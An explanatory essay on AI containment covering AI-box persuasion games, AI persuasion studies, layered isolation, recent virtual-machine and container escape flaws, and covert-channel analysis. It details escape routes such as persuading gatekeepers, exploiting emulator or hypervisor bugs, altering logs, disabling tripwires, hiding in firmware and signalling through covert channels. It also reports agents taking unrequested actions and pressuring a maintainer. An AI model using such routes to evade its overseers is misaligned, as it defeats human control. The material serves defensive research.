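Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had been arguing with people who said that no words could make them release an AI system once they had decided not to. In 2002 he offered to test this in a role-play. One person plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They talk by text for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small sum.

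The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including illogic and dropping out of character, but has to keep talking. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats. Only a voluntary release counts. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI system could use to get loose, the AI player has still not won. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. (Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after the first two games, but says he had followed the ones for the AI player in both.)

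Eliezer Yudkowsky played the role of a confined AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean that July for $20, and both agreed to release him. People then began to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to do the same. He played three more games, won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

Others have repeated the exercise with mixed results. *AI Boxing*, a page on the LessWrong discussion forum's wiki, lists 26 trials by Justin Corwin, who approached his subjects himself and set no time limit. It reports that gatekeepers released Corwin and Eliezer Yudkowsky on many occasions but not all. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, by a forum member called Tuxedage, reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, under stricter rules that made the gatekeeper read and consider every argument. Tuxedage had lost an earlier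 game and lost two more soon afterwards. A later player described losing as the gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

There is no reliable count of all the AI-box games. Tuxedage at first believed that only two people had ever won as the AI, then had to add another victory.

Yampolskiy called Yudkowsky's games unscientific and said they were designed to show that confinement is impossible. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since his page describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". He defends keeping the logs secret by arguing that people who read a winning argument would tell themselves it wouldn't have worked on them. That may well be true, but secrecy also keeps others from judging whether the argument would work on a trained operator. In the game that Tuxedage won as the AI, one outsider read the logs and confirmed that the players had followed the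 rules.

The games are evidence against the claim that people can't be persuaded if they can't imagine an argument that would move them. Some such people changed their minds within hours, even though the persuader was a human rather than an advanced AI. But we can't estimate from these games how often this would happen. Yudkowsky won three of the five, so even if his opponents had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, and he lost two of the three games with the largest stakes.

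It is also hard to say whether the rules make the game easier or harder for the AI player than the real situation would be. The AI player is only a person, has a few hours and may not win by a trick, but the rules also remove most of the protections a laboratory could provide. A single gatekeeper decides on the release and may not consult anyone. If he asks for a week to think it over, the AI player can declare that the week has passed.

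A week to reconsider might have changed the decision of SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage. SoundLogic later said that after a fair bit of thought they no longer stood by the decision, and compared it to a phase they had been in.

### Measured persuasion

The evidence on how well AI systems persuade people is now much better, though none of it comes from a containment test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Its four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people they tried to persuade.

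In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers assigned persuaders at random and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

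The researchers told the AI systems to rely on providing information, which earlier work had found to be the most effective strategy for changing attitudes. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one such earlier study, which covered 19 models and more than 76,000 participants.

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
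|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI systems that had beaten them and see what an AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. No individual persuader's estimated effect was above the average for AI.

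The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been the amount of information they could supply. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers slowed the AI systems to the debaters' speed and shortened their messages to match, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The claims didn't have to be true, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

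In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control, a conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

These findings weaken the case for relying on information hiding. The participants were strangers to their persuaders, whose advantage came from making many claims about the subject under discussion. Withholding personal facts about the staff would probably not remove that advantage.

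But a gatekeeper is in a very different position from these participants, who had no duty to resist, little to lose and no warning that their partner might be working against them. Moving someone 13 points on a scale of support for a policy is much easier than getting a trained employee to break a rule that she knows exists for this situation. The AI systems were also following instructions to persuade, and none was trying to escape.

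Initial disagreement did not protect participants much. Among initial opponents of the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Knowing the subject may help a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. But these figures compare AI with human persuaders and do not measure how well participants resisted AI. An operator might also talk to the same system every day for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

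When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading offers little protection if a gatekeeper can release the system at the moment she is most convinced, but it helps more if a release takes time.

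### Choosing and training the operators

Babcock and colleagues think human weaknesses are in one respect easier to manage here than in an ordinary company, where any of thousands of employees might open a malicious attachment. Only a few people need to deal with a contained AI system directly, so its developers can screen and train them carefully. But the system may try to trick those few people in extremely clever ways, and the stress of such high stakes may lead them to make mistakes. The guidelines also warn that an employee might release the system deliberately for ideological reasons, and that a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies. Screening could help with both problems, so it would be useful even if the system never tried to persuade anybody.

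There is less reason to be confident that training would protect operators. The guidelines note that nobody had yet explored countermeasures to the tactics used in the AI-box games. The coaching in the persuasion experiments taught people to persuade others, not to resist persuasion.

Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to commit in advance to refusing whatever happens, give half-hearted answers to difficult questions, and suppress any sympathy for the AI. These tactics may help a gatekeeper win the game, but they are poorly suited to testing an AI system. An operator who refuses to consider the system's output will not learn much about the system and may miss a genuine warning that something has gone wrong.

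Laboratories can depend less on one person's resistance by giving the power to release the system only to people who do not talk to it. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers, but left those tests for others to run. How much a committee helps depends on how many members must agree to a release. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of persuading each of three gatekeepers, independently of the others. If all three must agree, its chance of release is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If any one of them can physically open the container, it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The first figure is too low if the three have similar training and talk to each other, because an argument that works on one will probably work on the rest.

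### Limiting conversation and access to outputs

*The AGI Containment Problem* treats the AI-box games as a reason to forbid two-way conversation with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence. Above a higher level, it recommends handling even log files and performance figures with great care. These precautions are sensible, but a handful of games can't show where either level lies. Operators who are not allowed to reply to a system will also find the system much harder to study, though they would still learn more than from multiple-choice answers.

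A milder option is to let people talk to the system but slow it down. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, the lead researcher of the persuasion experiments calls this "a concrete mitigation". Operators could impose it with a program outside the AI system that delays and shortens its messages. But slowing the AI only made it as persuasive as the coached debaters, who still moved people by nearly 10 points. The limit would also be less effective against a system that argued better than today's models and needed fewer claims to persuade. And it would inconvenience anyone who wanted a long technical answer, which would arrive at about 35 words a minute.

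None of this helps if the system's messages reach untrained people. Babcock and colleagues point out that an action that releases an AI system, such as plugging something in, may look harmless, and somebody outside the project may not understand what it does. Yudkowsky's example is a night janitor with a mobile phone, whom he deliberately leaves out of his game. A system might also use an image to hide a message for someone far away.

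The guidelines suggest warning everyone who works near the system about actions that carry unexpected risks. They also suggest controlling how people view the system's outputs and adding noise to them to destroy hidden messages. For instance, randomly changing the least significant digits of an image's colors would erase a message stored there without visibly altering the picture. Noise is much less useful against a persuasive paragraph, because the message is in the words that people are supposed to read.

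A closed laboratory can keep a research prototype's outputs from untrained people. A company can hardly do the same with a commercial language model, because most customers have no training in resisting the model. It is also difficult with an agent that can send messages. Agents have already put pressure on a software maintainer whom no laboratory had screened or trained. Developers would have to restrict whom such an agent can contact as well as who may use it.

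## Layered isolation: what an AI container must do

A contained system that can't persuade anybody may still escape through a flaw in the software around it. *The AGI Containment Problem* and the guidelines Babcock and colleagues published a year later deal mainly with this route. They use "AI container" to mean the whole set of barriers around a system under test, which may include software containers such as Docker's.

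The earlier paper motivates its proposals with a thought experiment about an AI system that plays Super Mario. The system is as capable as one of the smartest humans, and its only goal is a high score. It learns to run and jump, then tries everything else that might affect the score. We would call some of what it finds bugs, but the system has no reason to treat them differently from the rest of the game.

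Human players have used such bugs to skip levels and even to run their own code on the console. The system could use the same trick to set the game's four-byte score field to its maximum, 2,147,483,647. It might stop there, but some test software copies the score into a wider format, which can hold a much higher number, before showing it to the AI system. The system might therefore look for a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the console, and use it to run code on the server. There it might discover other games of Mario with low scores, the internet, and human beings.

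Only the human players' tricks have happened. The rest is conjecture, and it assumes a system that keeps looking for reward well beyond the game it was given. Each escape from a restricted environment would raise that system's score enormously, so it would be doing what its designers rewarded, even without a wish to escape or a hostile author like the one Lampson imagined. The emulator would also become a security barrier, although the people who wrote it presumably never thought of it as one.

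*The AGI Containment Problem* infers that many systems under test would share certain goals. A system that knows about a test will probably want to pass it, even if it lacks the property researchers are testing for. It will also want to control the test environment if it can, so testing such a system can itself be dangerous.

### Six requirements

An AI container has to confine the system and give researchers results they can trust. Ideally, everything the system does is a series of calculations whose outputs depend only on their inputs. Each of the paper's six requirements rules out a way of departing from this ideal.

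The container must prevent unintended input and output, so that researchers know exactly what the system interacts with. Besides cutting off the internet, the container should stop the system from signaling by radio interference, recovering deleted files from unused parts of a disk, or storing information that it can read in a later test.

The container must protect logs and debugging information, so that a programmer who inspects the system sees the computation it actually performed, not a version the system has altered. Ordinary security ratings may give flaws in this protection little weight. Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0006* (2026), a security advisory for VMware's virtualization software, includes a flaw that lets a malicious administrator perform certain actions without leaving a log entry, and rates it 2.7 out of 10. An AI system would need an administrator's rights to exploit it. But if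 it got them, the missing entries might matter more to researchers than a crash, because they would notice a crash.

Researchers also need reliable checks, including tripwires that halt a test when something goes wrong. The system should not be able to remove them or examine them in detail.

Tests must be reproducible. If the system does something strange, researchers should be able to add instruments, run it again on the same inputs and see the same behavior. All randomness should therefore come from a recorded seed. Reproducing a run is difficult with today's agents even when they are working normally. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding, and an agent that reads live web pages may not get the same inputs twice.

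After a test, researchers need a secure reset that returns the hardware to a clean state. Erasing the disk isn't enough because it leaves behind firmware, the built-in software that controls many components. Babcock's slides, also titled *The AGI Containment Problem*, list malicious programs that hide in hard disk controllers and USB devices, and one that survives a restart by staying in the graphics processor. The AI system should never have access that would let it rewrite firmware.

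Finally, the container must isolate tests from each other when they run at the same time or on the same hardware. Otherwise two copies of a system could coordinate what they show the researchers.

The slides add that only code the researchers want should run, and only where they want it. A game-playing program can meet this condition, but a coding agent can hardly do so because its job is to write and run new code.

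An air gap meets only part of the first requirement. Even on a server with no network connection, the Mario system could take over the emulator, write perfect results into the log, disable its tripwires and leave a copy of itself in the disk's firmware for the next test. The researchers might then conclude that the system was safe and connect it to the internet.

### Five ways to isolate a program

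No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, and the papers propose combining existing tools rather than writing a new one. Babcock and colleagues sort the tools into five categories.

Language-based isolation relies on the rules of the programming language. If a program contains no networking functions, it shouldn't be able to open a network connection, however clever it is. But in languages such as C++, common mistakes let a program corrupt its own memory and run code that nobody wrote. Safer languages prevent most such mistakes, but programs written in them usually call libraries that aren't safe. Hardware can fail too. In an attack called RowHammer, a program reads two rows of memory over and over until bits change in the row between them. Researchers have done this from JavaScript, which browsers run in a sandbox.

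An AI system might exploit flaws in its own code. If one of its modules mishandles very large numbers, the system could trigger the fault by "thinking about" such a number. This is a conjecture about systems with a particular design, and nobody has reported a case.

Operating-system sandboxes make the kernel refuse most of a program's requests. With the basic version of Linux's seccomp, a program permanently limits itself to reading, writing and closing files it has already opened. This restriction adds little overhead and removes many opportunities for attack. But because the kernel enforces it, a flaw in the kernel can defeat it, as with software containers.

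Virtual machines can limit the system's network traffic and stop it from rewriting firmware, which helps with the secure reset. But virtualization software has flaws too, and in 2016 researchers were still finding ways to escape the leading products.

In instruction-level emulation, a program imitates a processor one instruction at a time, so the untrusted code never runs directly on the real one. Malware analysts use it heavily because it lets them watch everything a program does. It is very slow, which makes it a poor fit for AI systems that already need enormous computing power. The emulator can also have bugs. The Mario system's last barrier was an emulator of this kind.

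Air gaps leave an intruder no network to attack, but they are inconvenient to work with and easy to break. Developers who need to solve a technical problem may create a connection without telling anybody. Babcock expected researchers to test advanced systems on networked computers because they need a network to do their work. In his slides for *The AGI Containment Problem*, he suggested that the likely compromise would be routers that limit where messages to and from the system can travel.

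### Clusters and graphics processors

One unsolved difficulty was that advanced AI systems run on many computers at once, which existing sandboxes were not designed for. Babcock and colleagues imagine a cluster whose machines are connected to each other but not to the internet. Each machine would run part of the untrusted system alongside a more privileged program that enforces the rules.

Every machine in such a cluster has to be configured correctly. If each of 1,000 machines independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious configuration mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The machines must also exchange data very quickly to work as one system, so a breach of one may expose the rest.

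Graphics processors, or GPUs, do most of the calculation in modern machine learning. Programs control them through a driver, which needs low-level access to the hardware and is extremely complicated. In Babcock's slides, a former NVIDIA developer estimates that a driver has one to two million lines of code to handle the hardware, plus another million for each programming interface it supports. According to *The AGI Containment Problem*, GPUs also share memory with the host but lack the protections that ordinary processors have. An AI in a virtual machine with GPU access therefore has a large additional target to attack.

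Babcock and colleagues suggest checking and limiting the commands that reach the driver, or modifying an open-source driver, but say they are not yet sure how best to address the risk.

### Defence in depth

Any tool may have an unknown flaw, so the papers propose several layers, arranged so that the system can attack an outer layer only after breaking the ones inside it. The Mario emulator could run in an operating-system sandbox, inside a virtual machine, on a host whose only connection passes through a restrictive router. A system that broke out of the emulator would still be in the sandbox and would need a different kind of flaw to reach the virtual machine's kernel. Intrusion detection in the outer layers would look for code running where it shouldn't, so researchers could stop the test before the system got further. These detectors would be harder for the system to notice or disable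 because it would not yet have reached the layer where they run.

An AI system's outputs can bypass all the layers of isolation. If a researcher opens an image from the system on her own computer, a flaw in the image viewer may let the system run code there. Even plain text carries some risk, since terminal programs obey hidden control codes, and the slides list past flaws that let displayed text execute commands. Software that receives logs can also be vulnerable. Broadcom reports a critical flaw in a VMware server component that receives log messages, which could let an attacker with network access run code on the server. *The AGI Containment Problem* considers routes through outputs more important to defend against because they reduce the effective number of layers.

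If a container has three layers, and the system has an independent 10% chance of breaching each, its chance of breaching all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Adding a 2% chance of a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats every layer at once, raises the total to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021, which is 21 times as high.

| Design of the container | Chance that the system gets out |
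|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.0010 |
| Three layers, with a 2% chance of a common fault | 0.0210 |
| Four layers, with a 2% chance of a common fault | 0.0201 |
| Three layers, with a 1% chance of a common fault | 0.0110 |

The probabilities are invented, but with figures like these a fourth layer barely reduces the total chance of failure, while halving the chance of a common fault nearly halves it. Finding what the layers have in common is therefore more useful than adding another.

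The same reasoning explains why secure reset matters so much. Suppose the system has a new 10% chance of breaching each layer in every test, and the layers share no common fault. If researchers reset everything after each test, the system will need 1,000 tests on average to get out, but if it can keep breached layers open, it will need only about 30.

Layers can also fail together without sharing a fault, because the same system attacks all of them. Suppose researchers don't know whether the system is good at finding security flaws. If it is, it breaches each layer with probability 0.19, and if it isn't, with probability 0.01. If both cases are equally likely, the average for each layer is still 0.1. But the chance of breaching all three is (0.19³ + 0.01³) / 2, or about 0.0034, more than three times the 0.001 for independent layers.

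Babcock and colleagues ask for "dissimilar" mechanisms and advise developers to combine tools from different categories. This helps, but two tools from different categories may still depend on the same kernel, administrator's password or management software. The calculation requires layers dissimilar enough that no single fault, mistake or stolen password defeats more than one of them. It also helps if the layers demand different skills from an attacker. For example, getting past a hypervisor takes technical skill, while getting past a person who has to plug in a cable takes persuasion, though a persuasive system might not find the person harder to get past.

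Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, points to a later proposal that goes further. Guillotine is a hypervisor for dangerous AI systems that engineers would design together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage. The proposal adds physical fail-safes like those in nuclear power plants and aircraft. These could still work after the AI had taken over all the software, provided that triggering them did not depend on that software.

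### The record of isolation software

For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws. They found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the past two years, and they expected many more to come to light. The flaws that people reported in 2025 and 2026 mostly bear this out. (The usual severity score runs from 0 to 10, with 7 and above "high" and 9 and above "critical".)

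For software containers, the shared kernel is still the main worry. The Hacker News' *18-Year-Old Linux SCTP Flaw Could Let Local Users Gain Root* (2026) reports that researchers at Tencent escaped a container through a flaw that had been in Linux's networking code since 2008. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes an attempt to break out of the company's own container platform with another kernel flaw. It concludes that default controls probably don't stop the attack, though additional layers of defence still help.

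Other flaws are in the software that starts containers. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes three in runc, the program Docker and Kubernetes normally use to start them. Exploiting these flaws requires starting a container with an unusual configuration. They would not help a system confined to a container that somebody else set up, but they might help a coding agent that writes its own configuration files.

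Security updates work only once they are installed. In June, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned that attackers were escaping from containers through a flaw for which an update had been available since 2022 (*High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel*, 2026).

Many engineers consider virtual machines a stronger boundary than software containers, but they too have had serious flaws in recent years. Mishcon de Reya's *VMware ESXi zero day exploits* describes a toolkit for breaking out of virtual machines whose timestamps predate VMware's public disclosure of the flaws it exploited by more than a year. BeyondMachines' *Critical VMware vulnerabilities enable virtual machine escape* reports that the 2025 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin revealed a critical flaw in one of VMware's virtual network adapters. A year later Broadcom fixed another critical flaw in the same adapter, and one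 more in VMware's desktop products followed in September 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Broadcom Patches Critical VM Escape Vulnerability in VMware Workstation and Fusion* (2026).

KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, runs much of the world's cloud computing. SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems* covers Januscape, a flaw that had been in KVM for 16 years when a researcher disclosed it in July 2026. Someone with full control of a virtual machine could use it to take over the host. GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM flaw could let privileged L1 guest code escape* and KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* describe two more flaws that came to light in August and November. Exploiting either one requires nested virtualization, in which a virtual machine runs a hypervisor of its own. Operators who don't need this feature can apply the principle of least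 privilege by switching it off.

The most instructive case is PwnEscape, a critical flaw that researchers disclosed in October 2026. According to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, the flaw was in the part of the host's kernel that handles network traffic from virtual machines, not in KVM itself. KVM runs inside that kernel with the same privileges as the networking code, as CNews' *Где остановится атака* (2026) ("Where the attack will stop") explains, so a flaw in either can expose the host.

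Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the researchers read some of the host's memory on the cloud company Vercel's production servers, but took full control only of machines in their own laboratory. They therefore showed less on real servers than some headlines suggested. Nobody had publicly established any malicious use.

PwnEscape is nearly a real example of the common fault in the calculation. Suppose a laboratory runs an AI system in a KVM virtual machine and uses the host's kernel to filter its network traffic and record its logs. The laboratory seems to have three barriers, but an intruder who controls the kernel controls all of them. If the filter runs on a separate router and the logs go to a separate computer, the intruder has defeated only the virtual machine. The router and the log computer should preferably not run the same kernel, since they might then share a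 flaw.

Clubic reports that the discovery took three days, using an automated system that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cost less than $700 in model queries. People directed the search and checked the results, so this was not an AI system finding its own way out. But Babcock and colleagues thought developers could probably fix every flaw that was easy enough for a human to find, and cheap AI assistance makes many more flaws easy to find. Defenders can use the same tools, and in this case they had a fix before the researchers published the details.

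Vercel learned of the flaw through a program that pays people to break out of its sandbox. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* puts the reward at $50,000. *The AGI Containment Problem* had suggested a similar test, in which a security researcher takes the place of the contained AI system and sees what they can do.

GPU drivers remain a problem too. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in May 2026, the worst with a severity score of 8.8. The UAE Cyber Security Council says that flaw is in the Linux driver and might let an attacker gain privileges and run code. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, rated the danger to its own clusters as high. An earlier flaw in the software that shares a GPU among virtual machines meant a guest could reach resources outside its own share, though the likely harm was only an interruption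 of service (GCVE, *CVE-2025-23285*, 2025).

After NVIDIA's announcement, someone responsible for air-gapped servers asked on the company's developer forum, in *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, whether they had to install the fix, since an attacker would need local access. The question is reasonable for an ordinary air-gapped server, because the air gap keeps most attackers away. An AI system under test already has local access, so the fix would be essential on its server.

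Taken literally, the 2017 claim still holds for VMware and for hosts that run KVM, both of which had flaws with critical scores. The examples from software containers and GPU drivers mostly score between 7 and 9. That difference may not matter much to researchers, since a flaw that scores 7.8 can still let an AI system escape.

The number of reported flaws is a poor measure of a product's safety because it also depends on how hard people look. CNews recommends asking where a successful attack would end and what the attacker would then control. The age of the flaws is more worrying. For 16 years, anyone able to find Januscape could have used it. Whether a barrier with such a flaw will hold depends on how skilled the system inside is, which may be what researchers are running the test to find out.

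### Isolation research since then

Researchers can now test these ideas on real agents, but they have mostly tested one barrier at a time. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and sorts them into 17 categories. Five of the papers deal with isolation and six with access control, which decides what actions an agent may take. None of these eleven compares its mechanism with one of the other kind on the same set of attacks.

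The value of defence in depth depends on how much the layers' failures overlap, which separate tests of each layer don't measure. Suppose a sandbox and a permission system each stop 90% of the attacks in a test set. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks will get past both. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, 10% will, and the second layer adds nothing.

The isolation papers make progress on some of the old requirements. One system that Rashidi describes can return an agent's environment to an earlier state within a few milliseconds. This would make it practical to reset an agent often, though restoring files and memory doesn't remove anything hidden in firmware.

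Rashidi also found that researchers tend to test defences against attacks they devised themselves. Rules from actual use do much worse. One team collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from the code-sharing site GitHub and had a language model look for ways around them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. None of the isolation or access-control papers tested its own defence against these bypasses.

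All the enforcement papers assume that the rules are correct. But a mistake in the rules can also make dissimilar layers fail together. If an operator mistakenly permits a dangerous internet address and copies the rule to the sandbox, the virtual machine and the router, all three will let the traffic through, however different their software is.

Isolation also does little to stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. In one experiment that Rashidi reports, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code took no unrequested actions when its instructions stated what it was authorized to do, but took them in 17.1% of runs when the experimenters removed that statement. A sandbox would not stop such an action if the agent needed the same permission for its real task.

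Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, and he did not try to reproduce the results of the papers he read. He infers the gaps from missing comparisons and citations, so somebody may have filled one in work he did not find. He proposes testing several isolation and access-control systems against the same attacks. Testing the forbidden-command lists this way would need no new infrastructure, because the team that found ways to bypass them has already released those bypasses.

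## Covert channels and how far the proposals deal with them

A sandbox can leak even if its software has no flaws, because programs that share a computer may be able to signal to each other through the covert channels Lampson described. The US Defense Department took up the problem in the 1980s because it wanted computers that could hold both secret and unclassified files.

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the department's criteria for evaluating computers, defines a covert channel as one that a program can use to transfer information in a way that violates the system's security policy. The definition covers Lampson's storage channels and what the chapter calls timing channels, which work by changing another program's response time.

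The department also published a guide for companies that wanted its approval. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, points out that if the policy already lets a program release information by ordinary means, it makes little sense to ask how the program might do so covertly. This applies to many of today's AI agents. For example, a coding agent with internet access has no need to signal by slowing down a processor. Covert channels matter mainly for systems whose developers have closed the ordinary routes, as the containment proposals recommend for dangerous systems.

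### Finding the channels

The criteria ranked systems in classes. Developers who wanted a B2 rating had to search thoroughly for storage channels. B3 extended the search to timing channels, and A1, the highest class, required formal (mathematical) methods. Gligor rejected improvised searches that an independent evaluator could not repeat.

In one method, developers make a table with a row for each operation that programs can request from the operating system and a column for each item of information the system shares among them. They mark which operations can change each item and which can reveal it. If one operation changes an item and another reveals it, two programs may be able to use that item to communicate.

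Process numbers are a simple example. Many systems gave each new process, or running program, a number one higher than the last. To receive a bit, a program starts two processes and compares their numbers. The bit is a one if there is a gap, because the sender started a process in between, and a zero otherwise. Neither program touches the other's files. Gligor puts the capacity of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems.

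The table also produces false alarms. An operation may change an item only under conditions that never occur, or in a way that can't carry a message. So before developers count a channel as real, they have to work out a realistic sequence of steps that two programs could use to communicate.

Noninterference analysis is a more ambitious method, in which analysts try to prove that nothing a program with access to secrets does can affect what a less privileged program can detect. A proof would partly answer Lampson's worry about incomplete lists, because it would also rule out channels that nobody had thought of. But it would cover only effects included in the formal description of the system, which would probably leave out heat and radio waves. Gligor warned that doing the analysis by hand might be impractical for systems of significant size, and no automated tools for such systems were available.

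### Estimating capacity

A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information. Gligor works through an example from Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, running on an IBM personal computer. The system kept a fixed-size table of files in use. The sender either filled the table or left a place free, and the receiver then tried to open a file, reading a failure as one and a success as zero.

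Opening a file took 12 milliseconds, closing one took 0.2, and switching between the two programs took 3. Averaged over the possible pairs of successive bits, the sender needed 3.05 milliseconds to set the signal, and the receiver needed 12.1 to read it and prepare for the next one. Two switches added 6 milliseconds. Each bit therefore took 21.15 milliseconds on average, for a capacity of about 47 bits per second.

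A more exact method counts the number *N*(*t*) of different messages that the sender could transmit in a time *t*. The capacity is the limit of log₂ *N*(*t*) / *t* as *t* grows. Unlike the simple average, this method allows for the sender's choice of code. If a zero takes much less time to send than a one, for example, the sender can use a code that consists mostly of zeros. For the file table, the two methods give almost the same answer, 47.3 and 47.6 bits per second.

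The estimates are deliberately based on conditions that favor the attacker, in which nothing else is running on the machine and the sender and receiver spend no time synchronizing. Other programs can reduce a channel's capacity by up to about 75%, but developers can't rely on those programs to be running.

The criteria were lenient, though, in not requiring developers to add up the bandwidths of channels that a program could use together. Twenty channels of 0.9 bits per second would each fall below a limit of one bit per second, but a program that could use them all at once would send 18 bits per second. Gligor recommended considering such combinations anyway. Doing so seems essential for AI containment, because a capable system might use twenty awkward channels where a human programmer would settle for one.

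### The Defense Department's thresholds

The criteria and the guide together give this advice:

| Capacity in bits per second | Advice |
|---|---|
| More than 100 | High; a secure system should not contain such a channel |
| 1 to 100 | Eliminate the channel or reduce it to 1 where practical, and be able to audit its use |
| 0.1 to 1 | Acceptable in most environments, but be able to audit its use where possible |
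| Less than 0.1 | Ignore |

The department chose the figure of 100 because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It thought a system should not be called secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device could display it. By that reasoning, the threshold would have risen enormously as equipment got faster, even though a password is as sensitive now as it was in 1985.

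Gligor found no specific policy behind the two lower thresholds and argued that the limit should depend on what the system holds. He imagined a collection of up to 10,000 classified satellite images, each about 2.1 million bits long. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak an image in about 200 seconds, or about 18 images an hour. Those 18 images are less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably detect the leak before it got much further, so he considered the threat negligible.

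He contrasted this with a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each of which is useful for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a key would leak in less than 11 minutes. He suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which leaking a key would take longer than its useful life. The tolerable capacity in the two cases differs by a factor of five million.

These thresholds are no longer official policy. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), which included the criteria, as withdrawn in January 2000. The method of analysis is still useful, and Gligor's objection to fixed thresholds also applies to AI containment.

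### Closing, slowing and auditing

The most reliable way to close a channel is to stop sharing the resource. If every program has its own fixed part of a table, no program can signal to another by filling the table. This wastes space when one program needs more than its share and another needs less. A processor is harder to divide, but the operating system can avoid running programs at the same time unless they have the same clearance level. In the worst case, every waiting program has a different level, and all processors but one are idle.

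A simpler option is to give a contained AI system its own machine. This removes the neighboring programs that might receive its signals, although the machine still needs some connection to whatever records the results. Running many tests at once this way is expensive.

When closing a channel is impractical, engineers can slow it down. The system can assign process numbers at random, which adds almost no overhead and can make the process-number channel's capacity negligible. For timing channels, "fuzzy time" adds random errors to the clock that programs can read, so that they can't measure small delays accurately. Fuzzy time reduced performance by 5% to 6% on a VAX computer. Engineers can also run extra programs to create noise, but even if this cut the file-table channel's capacity by 75%, about 12 bits per second would remain, well above the threshold of 1 bit per second.

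Delays work better against the file-table channel. The table rarely fills in normal work, so the system can wait before reporting that it is full. The sender may respond with an encoding that needs fewer failures, so engineers have to recalculate the channel's capacity after adding the delay.

Auditing leaves a channel open but records its use. Gligor treats it mainly as a deterrent to users who would not want to be caught. It is hard to do well, because the operations that carry a message are also part of innocent work. If the sender encrypts the message, the record may show that something leaked but not what. Auditing is impractical for some timing channels. It may also do little to deter an AI system, though the system's operators could still shut it down if they read the record in time.

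Finally, developers had to test their defences by measuring what capacity remained.

### A shared processor and an air gap

On most computers, programs take turns on a processor, and each turn lasts a small fraction of a second. A program can send a one by using its whole turn, or a zero by giving up the turn early. Another program on the same processor reads these bits by measuring how long it waits for its next turn. The receiver needs only a clock and permission to run.

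Gligor estimated that this channel could carry 5 to 300 bits per second on systems comparable to the fast workstations of 1993. He thought attackers were unlikely to use it, because they do not control the schedule and other programs disturb the signal.

A covert channel across an air gap needs a receiver outside the computer. The electrical currents in a working computer give off weak radio waves, which a program can alter by choosing which operations to run. In *GSMem*, Guri, Kachlon and colleagues (2015) used this effect to send data from an air-gapped computer at mobile phone frequencies. With a dedicated but affordable receiver, they picked up the signal from more than 30 metres away.

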